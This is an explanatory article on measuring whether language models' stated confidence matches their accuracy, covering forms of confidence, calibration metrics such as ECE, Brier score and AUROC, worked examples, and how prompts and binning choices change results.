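# Calibration of AI Confidence Against Benchmarks and Real Outcomes, and the Reporting of Overconfidence

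## What does it mean for an AI system's confidence to be calibrated?

A forecaster or an AI system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot gives a thousand answers, each with 80% confidence. It is calibrated at that level if about 800 are right, overconfident if only 650 are right, and underconfident if 950 are right. Meteorologists, statisticians and psychologists developed the idea for human judgment decades before chatbots existed. Researchers now apply it to large language models, which produce the text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to agents, which are language models with tools for carrying out tasks on a computer.

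Checking calibration requires a confidence score and a judgment of whether the output was correct for every case (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). Confidence is the probability a system gives, in words, numbers or internal scores, that its answer, action or forecast will prove right. The outcome that determines correctness may be the answer key of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), the result of running a program's tests, or an event in the world.

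### Rain forecasts and chatbot answers

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the definition of calibration that AI researchers still cite. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events they assigned a probability of 30% occur, and likewise at every other probability. Judging calibration therefore takes many forecasts. If a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, tomorrow's weather alone can't show whether 30% was a good number. Plotting the share of events that occurred against the probability announced gives the forecaster's calibration curve, which is the diagonal if the forecaster is well calibrated. The same test works for ranges. If a forecaster gives many temperature ranges with 75% confidence, such as 63 to 67 degrees for the day's maximum, three quarters of them should contain the actual temperature.

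People can meet this standard. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, based on American forecasting programmes, that weather forecasters can give such probabilities reliably.

The definition does not require a "true" probability of rain for any one day. Such a probability would require a set of days alike in every relevant respect, and Dawid doubted that anyone could identify one. This matters for chatbots because most questions people ask them do not involve chance. The freezing point of mercury is fixed, so an answer about it is either right or wrong. A confidence of 80% still makes sense when applied to many answers, because about four fifths of the answers given with that confidence should be right.

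In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid's test to eleven language models. They gave the models trivia, exam questions and other tasks, and asked each time for a probability between 0 and 1 of being correct. Mean confidence in the favoured answer was 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the share of answers that are right, which here is nine percentage points.

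An average like this can hide opposite errors. The models in that study were overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on science trivia. Dawid's paper gives a stricter criterion for calibration that would reveal the difference. It applies to any set of forecasts selected by a rule that uses only what was known before each outcome. If *π* is the average probability announced in the set and *p* is the share of events that occurred, a forecaster whose probabilities are sound should have *p* close to *π* in every large set selected this way, such as all days that follow a rainy day. Someone who announced the same chance of rain every day could match the yearly total but fail on that set, because rain tends to follow rain. The rule cannot use the outcomes being forecast, because selecting only dry days would force *p* to zero and could make any forecaster look badly calibrated.

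Dawid also proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and who learns each day's result before making the next forecast, must give probability one to *p* − *π* shrinking to zero as the test set grows. Such a forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, however poor the record so far. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of rational belief, since no realistic forecaster is so sure. A forecaster's assurance that its probabilities are sound is therefore no evidence that they are, and calibration has to be checked against outcomes.

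### How developers train language models

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first pre-train the model on an immense body of text and other data, which yields a "base model". For text, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by adjusting its weights to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that match people's preferences and penalise others. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward outputs that pass a check for correctness, as in mathematics or programming. Many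 recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Pre-training tends to produce calibrated next-token probabilities, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), and the later stages can disturb that calibration.

### Four forms of confidence

A weather forecaster announces one number. A language model offers several candidates for "its confidence", and they need not agree.

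**Token probability** comes directly from the machinery of prediction. On a multiple-choice question, researchers read off the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the answer belongs, and rescale them to sum to one. The largest is the model's confidence in its answer. For a longer answer *y* of *T* tokens to a question *x*, they multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens:

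p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of about 0.35, so researchers often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens, which brings the figure back to 0.9. More fundamentally, the product measures the probability of one wording, so "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" split the probability of the same claim between them. Many commercial services also don't give users access to token probabilities.

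**Verbalized confidence** is the confidence a model expresses in writing, either as a percentage ("I am 85% sure") or as a hedge ("probably"). In a variant called P(True), the model rates a proposed answer instead of producing one. Hedges are harder than percentages to compare with outcomes because readers do not attach a single number to them. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, recruited ten readers in each of seven languages and asked them for the lowest and highest confidence that an AI's phrasing conveyed. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, and Japanese readers gave the strongest phrases lower values than readers of the other languages did.

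**Agreement among repeated answers** can be measured from the model's answers alone. Researchers ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculate the share of runs that end in the same answer. The idea is that confident models "should yield stable answers across repeated generations", as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) puts it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that, when asked for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Comparing the three answers reveals a problem that no single answer would have shown. But agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that has learned a common mistake can repeat it every time.

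**The choice to answer or abstain** is the coarsest form of expressed confidence. Answering instead of writing "I don't know" implies that the system's confidence is high enough to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. None abstained. They answered with a statistical term, an investment fund and a shopping scheme, all of which were wrong.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether abstention in four models reflects confidence or only a habit of declining certain kinds of question. They first asked the models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the token probability of the chosen option as a measure of confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. The models declined more often when their earlier confidence was lower,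 and this relation was about ten times as strong as that of any rival explanation, such as the topic of the question. In one model, the researchers also identified the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes confident from unconfident answers. Adding this pattern to the model's processing made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often.

So abstention shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below a threshold, and that threshold varies. The prompt in this experiment warned the models that some questions might have no correct option and urged caution, although every question had one. Even so, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, declined only 4% of the time, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

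A claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete without the form of confidence it refers to, because the four forms can diverge. Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions and stated percentages the worst. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which form looks better can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even for the same answers.

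### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Dawid noted that, by his own criterion, a forecaster who announces Denver's long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. That forecast is useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella today. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the same example for language models, where a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time counts as calibrated.

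Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right cases from wrong ones by confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Three imaginary models, each of which answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, show how a model can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa.

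| Model | Confidence it gives | Mean confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every answer | 70% | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 70% | Yes | 0.74 |
| C | 95% on the 70 right answers, 90% on the 30 wrong ones | 93.5% | No, overconfident by 23.5 points | 1 |

All three models have the same accuracy, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone would rank them equally. Model B is the most useful to a person who takes the confidence numbers at face value, because the answers it gives with 50% confidence are the ones to check elsewhere. Model C would mislead that person badly, because it gives its wrong answers with 90% confidence.

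Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that discrimination is less useful in deployment than calibration. That holds for users who see only the stated confidence, but it is less clear for a developer who has a record of past answers. The developer of Model C could learn from the record that answers labelled "90%" have always been wrong, and change the labels. Relabelling can't help with Model A, because its confidence carries no information about which answers are right. A rescaling that keeps the order of the confidences can improve calibration but does not change AUROC, as Kumaran and colleagues note of the adjustment they applied to their own models' probabilities.

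### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists studied overconfidence in people first, and used the word to mean several things. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorted the studies into three groups.

Overestimation means rating one's own performance too highly. A student who believes she got five of ten quiz questions right, when she got three, has overestimated her score. Overplacement means ranking oneself too highly relative to others, as when a student thinks he came top but half the class did better. Overprecision means being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for a numerical range, such as one they are 90% certain contains the length of the Nile. People make these ranges far too narrow, and fewer than half contain the right figure.

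These three kinds of overconfidence can point in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores yet rank themselves below others. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, the average participant saw only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming self-flattery. Someone who expected to get five questions right but got two has only a vague sense of how she did, so she sensibly guesses a score between two and five, which is an overestimate. She knows even less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to five, and she concludes that she did worse than they did. On an easy quiz, the same reasoning leads people to underestimate their own scores but rank themselves above others, which is overplacement.

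The most common way of measuring overconfidence cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Researchers ask people, one question at a time, how sure they are that their answer is right. Moore and Healy's example is a quiz item on whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. A person who picks "liqueur" with 95% confidence, when 75% would be warranted, overestimates her chance of being right and is also too certain of a fact. The same 20-point gap measures both errors. To separate them, a test must let a person be too sure that she did badly. That is impossible with two options, because anyone very sure that "precious stone" is wrong would also be very sure that "liqueur" is right, and would choose it.

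Asking a model about a whole set of items can separate overestimation from overprecision. Suppose a language model answers six of ten questions correctly, then gives a 99% probability that its score is exactly four. It has underestimated its performance and is overprecise about it. Michael and colleagues measured confidence item by item and report 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Their method cannot determine how much of the nine-point gap comes from a model's inflated view of its own performance and how much comes from excessive certainty about facts. It also doesn't measure overplacement, which a researcher could test only by asking a model to estimate other models' scores as well as its own.

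## How is stated confidence scored against outcomes?

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) catalogues 82 ways of comparing confidence with outcomes. Different metrics can rank the same models differently. Six are common in work on language models: the reliability diagram, the signed gap, expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score, the log score and AUROC. All six use the confidence cᵢ in each answer *i*, between 0 and 1, and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

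Suppose an imaginary model gives 100 answers and uses only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | +15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | +15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 14 | 70% | −15 points |

In all, 72 of the 100 answers are right.

### The reliability diagram and the signed gap

A reliability diagram is Dawid's calibration curve drawn from a table like this one. Each group of answers becomes a point, with its mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Confidence equals accuracy on the diagonal, so overconfident groups fall below it and underconfident groups fall above it. Here the 95% and 75% groups lie 15 points below the diagonal and the 55% group lies 15 points above it. A good diagram also gives the number of answers in each group,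 which the points alone do not show.

The signed gap is the difference already used to measure overconfidence:

signed gap = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ) = mean confidence − share right

N is the number of answers. Mean confidence in the example is (50 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.55) / 100 = 0.81, and the share right is 0.72, so the signed gap is 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09. The sign shows whether confidence is too high or too low overall. Some authors subtract confidence from accuracy instead, as in the signed calibration error in Lane's review, which makes overconfidence negative.

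### Expected calibration error

ECE first sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, known as bins. If group *k* has nₖ answers, mean confidence cₖ and share right aₖ, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

The ECE measures how far confidence is from accuracy on average, regardless of direction. In the example, every group is off by 0.15, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.15.

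The ECE is larger than the signed gap because the 55% group is underconfident. The signed gap subtracts that group's 0.03 from the other two groups' contributions (0.075 + 0.045 − 0.03 = 0.09), while the ECE adds it because the formula uses absolute values. If all three groups had erred in the same direction, the two measures would be equal in size. An ECE well above the size of the signed gap is therefore a sign of errors in both directions, but ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

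Neither measure rewards discrimination. A constant 72% would score zero on both, like the unvarying rain forecast for Denver. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes this weakness of ECE. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, a constant can give a low ECE without being well chosen. A model that always states 99% confidence and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of only 0.02.

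### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the example, a right answer with 95% confidence has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one has 0.95² = 0.9025. The squared errors add up to 9.125 for the 50 answers in that group, 7.875 for the 75% group and 4.65 for the 55% group. The total is 21.65, and dividing it by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.2165. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. A constant confidence of 50% always gives 0.25. The Brier score measures how good the individual probabilities were, so it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

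It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. Suppose an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model announces *c*. The expected penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on *c*, and it is zero when *c* equals *q*. If *q* is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for announcing 0.7 and 0.2725 for announcing 0.95. Without the square, the score would reward exaggeration, because the average penalty under the absolute difference |c − y| would be 0.42 for announcing 0.7 and only 0.30 for announcing 1.

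The log score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to what actually happened, averaged over all answers:

log score = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

The log score measures much the same thing as the Brier score but gives a much larger penalty for near-certain errors. The log penalty for a wrong answer is 3.0 at 95% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.90 to just under 1. A single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the whole log score infinite.

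Models do sometimes give wrong answers with 100% confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. Researchers can avoid infinite scores by capping confidence at, for example, 99.9%, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. Lane points out that mistakes in the answer key cause a similar problem, because one wrong label can dominate the average.

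### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination by comparing every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The example has 72 right and 28 wrong answers, which make 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 828 pairs, and the two tie in 700. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (828 + 350) / 2,016, or about 0.58, which is not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

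The ties matter because each one pulls the result towards 0.5, and they are common in real data. In Dai and Wang's experiment, the three numbers each model gave most often made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings.

### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

A Brier score of 0.2165 could come from bad calibration, weak discrimination or hard questions. In 1973 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who also worked with Winkler on rain forecasts, showed how to separate the three. With *a* for the overall share of right answers,

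Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is **reliability**, the average squared distance between confidence and accuracy. Despite the name, a low value is good. Every group in the example is off by 0.15, so reliability is 0.15² = 0.0225.

The second term is **resolution**, which measures how much accuracy differs from group to group. The formula subtracts it because a higher value is better. The groups' accuracies of 80%, 60% and 70% are close to the overall 72%, so resolution is only 0.5 × 0.08² + 0.3 × 0.12² + 0.2 × 0.02² = 0.0076. Forecasting sites also use "resolution" to mean settling a question, which is unrelated.

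The third term is **uncertainty**, the Brier score of a forecaster whose stated confidence is always the overall share of right answers. Here it is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The three terms combine to give the full Brier score, 0.0225 − 0.0076 + 0.2016 = 0.2165.

The imaginary model thus scored worse than a constant 72% would have, because it lost more through poor calibration than it gained by separating answers with different accuracy. The developer could fix the calibration by replacing 95%, 75% and 55% with the observed 80%, 60% and 70%, which would reduce the reliability term to zero and the Brier score to 0.1940. That figure overstates the benefit, because the correction would fit new answers less well than the ones it came from. Lowering the score further would require confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

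The formula is exact when all answers in a group have the same confidence. Lane considers it less useful for algorithms than for human forecasters, because people favour round numbers while an algorithm rarely gives the same probability twice. That objection mostly does not apply to chatbots that state a percentage, because they also repeat values. The six models in Dai and Wang's experiment used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers available.

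*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) uses the decomposition to compare three forms of confidence on the same 842 questions. The first is a verbal label, such as "fairly confident", converted to a probability. The second comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The third is agreement among ten answers to the same question. All the results below were calculated after a recalibration step.

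| Form of confidence | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | 0.0366 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Internal probe | 0.0500 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.0704 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Verbal labels rank first by ECE and last by Brier score. Only 28% of the answers were right, and the probabilities from verbal labels stayed close to that figure, never exceeding 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. This kept ECE low but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among answers had twice the resolution, which more than made up for its worse calibration. The models all came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had at most 7 billion parameters, so the three forms may rank differently on other models. Still, the experiment shows that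 choosing a form of confidence by ECE alone can lead to choosing the least informative one.

### How many answers are enough?

The apparent underconfidence in the example's 55% group may be luck, because the group has only 20 answers. The standard error of a share *a* among *n* answers, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 14 right out of 20, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would get 14 or more right out of 20 about one time in eight. The 15-point gap in the 95% group is unlikely to be chance, because that group has 50 answers and a standard error of under 6 points.

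The signed gap over all 100 answers has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 18 points. That is barely enough to show that the model is overconfident.

When a measure has no simple formula for its standard error, researchers can estimate it with the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new set of answers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculates the measure, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the original figure is. If a model answered each question several times, the researcher should draw whole questions, with all their answers, because three answers to one question carry less information than answers to three questions.

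In small samples, chance also makes ECE too high on average. Even if a group's true accuracy equals its confidence, the observed share of correct answers will usually differ slightly from that confidence, and ECE counts every difference as a positive error because it uses absolute values, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) explains. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 50, 30 and 20 answers at the three confidence levels in the example would have an average ECE of about 0.05. Its signed gap would average zero, since differences in opposite directions cancel.

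Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating models whose true calibration they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a separate simulation, they used a test for miscalibration with a 5% false alarm rate. With fewer than 500 samples, the test reliably detected only errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 samples. These thresholds assume confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a version of ECE that squares the gaps, so they do not apply exactly to chatbots that repeat a few round numbers. They are still a reason to distrust small differences in ECE on a benchmark of a few hundred questions. ECE values from benchmarks of different sizes are also not comparable, because the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

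One remedy is to estimate the error that chance alone would produce and subtract it. For squared gaps, this is roughly each group's squared standard error. In the example, the correction lowers the reliability term from 0.0225 to about 0.016.

### How the choice of bins changes ECE

The imaginary model uses three confidence levels, so the groups are obvious. When confidence takes many values, researchers have to choose bins, and their choice affects the result. They often use ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on).

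In the example, suppose a researcher uses four bins, each 0.25 wide, so that 0.75 falls on a boundary. If 0.75 belongs to the lower bin, the 75% and 55% groups merge into 50 answers with mean confidence of 67% and accuracy of 64%. Their opposite errors almost cancel, and ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.09. If 0.75 belongs to the upper bin, the 75% group joins the 95% group, which errs in the same direction, and ECE for the same answers stays at 0.15.

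Dai and Wang found comparable swings in real data when they measured the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty bins of equal width, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

*Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of language models that process audio, prefers bins with equal numbers of answers because bins of equal width can be almost empty, which makes their accuracy very noisy. Roelofs and colleagues likewise found less bias with equal-number bins. According to Lane, however, some of these bins cover a wide range of confidence and hide differences within it. If a model uses only a handful of confidence values, the simplest solution is to give each common value its own bin.

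ECE comes out too low with too few bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside a bin, and too high with too many, because each bin holds few answers and chance adds to the measured error. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper limits on this bias and, from these, the number of bins that minimises it. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the best number of bins grew with the sample size.

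Roelofs and colleagues also proposed ECE-sweep, which uses the data to set the number of bins. It starts with two bins holding equal numbers of answers and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements. The method assumes that accuracy truly rises with confidence and treats any dip as noise. In the example, the 55% group was right more often than the 75% group. With so few answers, that may well be noise, but if a model really behaved this way, the sweep could hide it.

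Smoothed ECE avoids bins by estimating accuracy at each confidence level from all nearby answers, weighting the closest most heavily. A small change in one answer's confidence then changes the result only slightly, whereas with bins it can move the answer across a boundary. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports smoothed diagrams alongside ordinary ECE for this reason. Smoothing still requires choosing how close counts as "nearby", and Roelofs and colleagues found in their tests that an older smoothing method did badly on realistic data.

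Cumulative measures avoid even that choice, so they have no arbitrary settings. They sort the answers by confidence and keep a running total of confidence minus outcome, divided by the number of answers. In the example, the total is −0.03 after the 55% group, +0.015 after the 75% group and +0.09 at the end. The calibration error is the largest absolute value, 0.09. This is smaller than the ECE of 0.15 because opposite errors offset each other in the running total.

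### Why Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable

A perfectly calibrated model has a Brier score of 0.25 on questions where its confidence is always 50%, and 0.09 on questions where its confidence is always 90%. Because calibration is perfect on both sets, the difference comes entirely from the uncertainty term.

The Brier score for guessing also depends on the number of options. On a four-option question, a model that picks at random and states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline. With two options and 50% confidence, the expected score is 0.25. A score of 0.20 is therefore worse than guessing on a four-option test but better than guessing on a two-option test.

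Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, provide a real case. They asked language models for the probability that events would happen, using 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket whose answers were already known. Here the outcome is 1 if the event happened. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, the Brier score was 0.207 on events up to the end of 2024, many of which the model could have read about in training, and 0.193 on events from mid-2025 onwards. It looks as if the model was better at forecasting events it had not seen. But the decomposition gives another explanation:

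| Component | Events to end of 2024 | Events from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Calibration improved, but resolution fell by slightly more, so the model's own contribution to the score got a little worse. The total score (lower is better) still fell because outcomes in the later set split roughly 69 to 31 instead of 63 to 37, and a more lopsided split improves the score of any constant forecast.

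A common adjustment is the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by that of a reference forecast. If the reference always forecasts the overall share, the imaginary model has a skill score of 1 − 0.2165/0.2016, or about −0.07. A negative value means the model did worse than the reference. To compare two models, Li and colleagues take the difference between their squared errors on each question that both answered, so that neither model benefits from an easier set.

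Brier scores on question benchmarks reflect accuracy as well as confidence, even when the models answer identical questions. Unlike a rain forecaster, who has no influence on how often it rains, a chatbot forecasts whether its own answers are right, so its accuracy sets the base rate. The score's uncertainty term is 0.0475 for a model with 95% accuracy and 0.2016 for one with 72%, which gives the more accurate model a large advantage from the start. A model that is right 5% of the time and always gives its confidence as 5% would also score 0.0475, so a Brier score can be interpreted only alongside accuracy.

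Missing answers can also distort a comparison. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) calculates calibration only from responses with a valid confidence number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead treat a refusal or unreadable response as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving it out would favour models that refuse most often on hard questions. Both rules are defensible, but they produce scores that can't be compared with each other.

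### Opposite errors in subgroups

Averaging across topics can hide opposite errors, even among answers given with the same confidence. Suppose the 30 answers with 75% confidence in the example were half history and half arithmetic, with 14 of the 15 history answers right but only 4 of the 15 arithmetic answers. The reliability diagram would show one point, 15 points below the diagonal, although the model is underconfident by 18 points on history and overconfident by 48 on arithmetic. Someone who used the model only for arithmetic would face a much larger error than the diagram shows, and lowering every 75% to 60% would make calibration on history worse.

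No choice of bins would reveal this, because all 30 answers have the same confidence. The researcher has to split them by something else, such as subject, language or type of user. Lane describes a version of the reliability diagram that plots two groups separately within each bin, with the groups chosen so that their accuracies differ as much as possible. A simpler approach is to report the signed gap for each subject, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues do for their four types of question. They found that one model was overconfident on some types and slightly underconfident on another.

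Splitting leaves fewer answers in each subgroup. With 15 answers, the standard error is about 6 points for history and 11 for arithmetic, so a difference as large as this one is detectable but a 10-point difference would not be. Searching through many possible splits will also turn up some large gaps by chance. Choosing the subgroups before looking at the outcomes, as Dawid's criterion requires, guards against selecting only those with the most striking gaps.

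## How much does the result depend on how confidence is obtained?

Even when researchers use only one form of confidence, the same model can look underconfident or overconfident about the same answers, depending on the prompt (the text the model receives) and how they convert its output into a probability. A calibration figure therefore reflects both the model and the method used to obtain its confidence.

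### The text before the answer

The token probability of an answer depends on all the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* measures the size of this effect by holding the answers fixed. The researchers put questions from four datasets to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which made 20 model-dataset pairs. The prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers kept each guess, its stated probability and its grade as right or wrong, then calculated the guess's token probability after different texts, including the question alone and the original prompt.

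| Confidence in the same answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The average ECE of the token probabilities barely changed, but the probabilities for the same answers went from underconfident to overconfident. After the question alone, they averaged 0.15 and were below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairs. After the original prompt, they averaged 0.73 and were above accuracy in all 20.

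ECE changed a great deal within individual pairs, rising in some and falling in others. When the prompt was the question alone, the ECE of stated confidence and the ECE of token probability differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the original prompt changed this gap by 0.287 on average, and in eight of the 20 pairs it clearly reversed which form of confidence was better calibrated. Calculating ECE differently changed the gap by less than 0.03 on average.

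The rise in AUROC shows that the prompt also changed the ranking of the answers by confidence, which no rescaling could do. Most of the rise came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 when added to the question. This is probably because a chatbot given only the question tends to begin with a full sentence, so it gives a short answer a low probability whether or not the answer is right.

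The grading rule also affected the comparison. On three of the datasets, the researchers first accepted any answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it, then accepted only exact matches. The stricter rule lowered accuracy by about 11 points. After the question alone, token probabilities were low and stated confidence was high, so the drop brought accuracy closer to token probability and further from stated confidence. The ECE gap therefore moved by 0.181 in favour of token probability. After the original prompt, both forms of confidence were already above accuracy, and the gap moved by only 0.005.

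The prompt's effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller for four of the five original models when they chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer. So it is mainly a problem for free-text answers, at least when the model doesn't reason first.

These differences may help explain why studies disagree about which form of confidence is better. Terranova and colleagues found token probabilities better calibrated than stated percentages, while Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better in most of their comparisons. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reviewed 15 earlier comparisons and found that four did not fully specify the text before the answer.

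They also tested whether a correction fitted with one prompt works with another. They fitted a recalibration rule to the token probabilities produced after one prompt, then applied it to those produced for the same answers after the other. With the more flexible of two kinds of rule, the Brier score worsened from 0.196 to about 0.32 in one direction and from 0.170 to about 0.32 in the other. Always stating 50% would have scored 0.25, so a company that calibrates a model under a test prompt and deploys it under a different one could get confidence estimates that are worse than a constant 50%.

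Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. In another test, the researchers supplied answers for the models to rate. Many trivia questions had several accepted forms of the answer, and the dataset's main form received 11 points more confidence than the first listed alternative. The main form received only 7 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. With the alternative form, the wrong answer received 2 points more than the right one. Confidence in supplied answers also tended to be higher for the model's own mistakes.

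### Reasoning that names the answer

A chain of thought changes what the final token probability measures. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but noticed a problem with having prompted the models to reason briefly before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. In the three models they could check, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence.

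The laws of probability show where the uncertainty goes. If *x* is the question, *r* a chain of thought and *a* an answer, then

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

The final token probability, P(a | x, r), is the probability of answer a given question x and a single chain of thought r. Suppose a model's reasoning arrives at C in six runs out of ten and at B in the other four, and the model gives the final letter a probability of 99% each time. Every run looks nearly certain, but the model's overall probability of answering C is only about 60%. Agreement among repeated answers estimates this overall probability because the answers come from different chains of thought.

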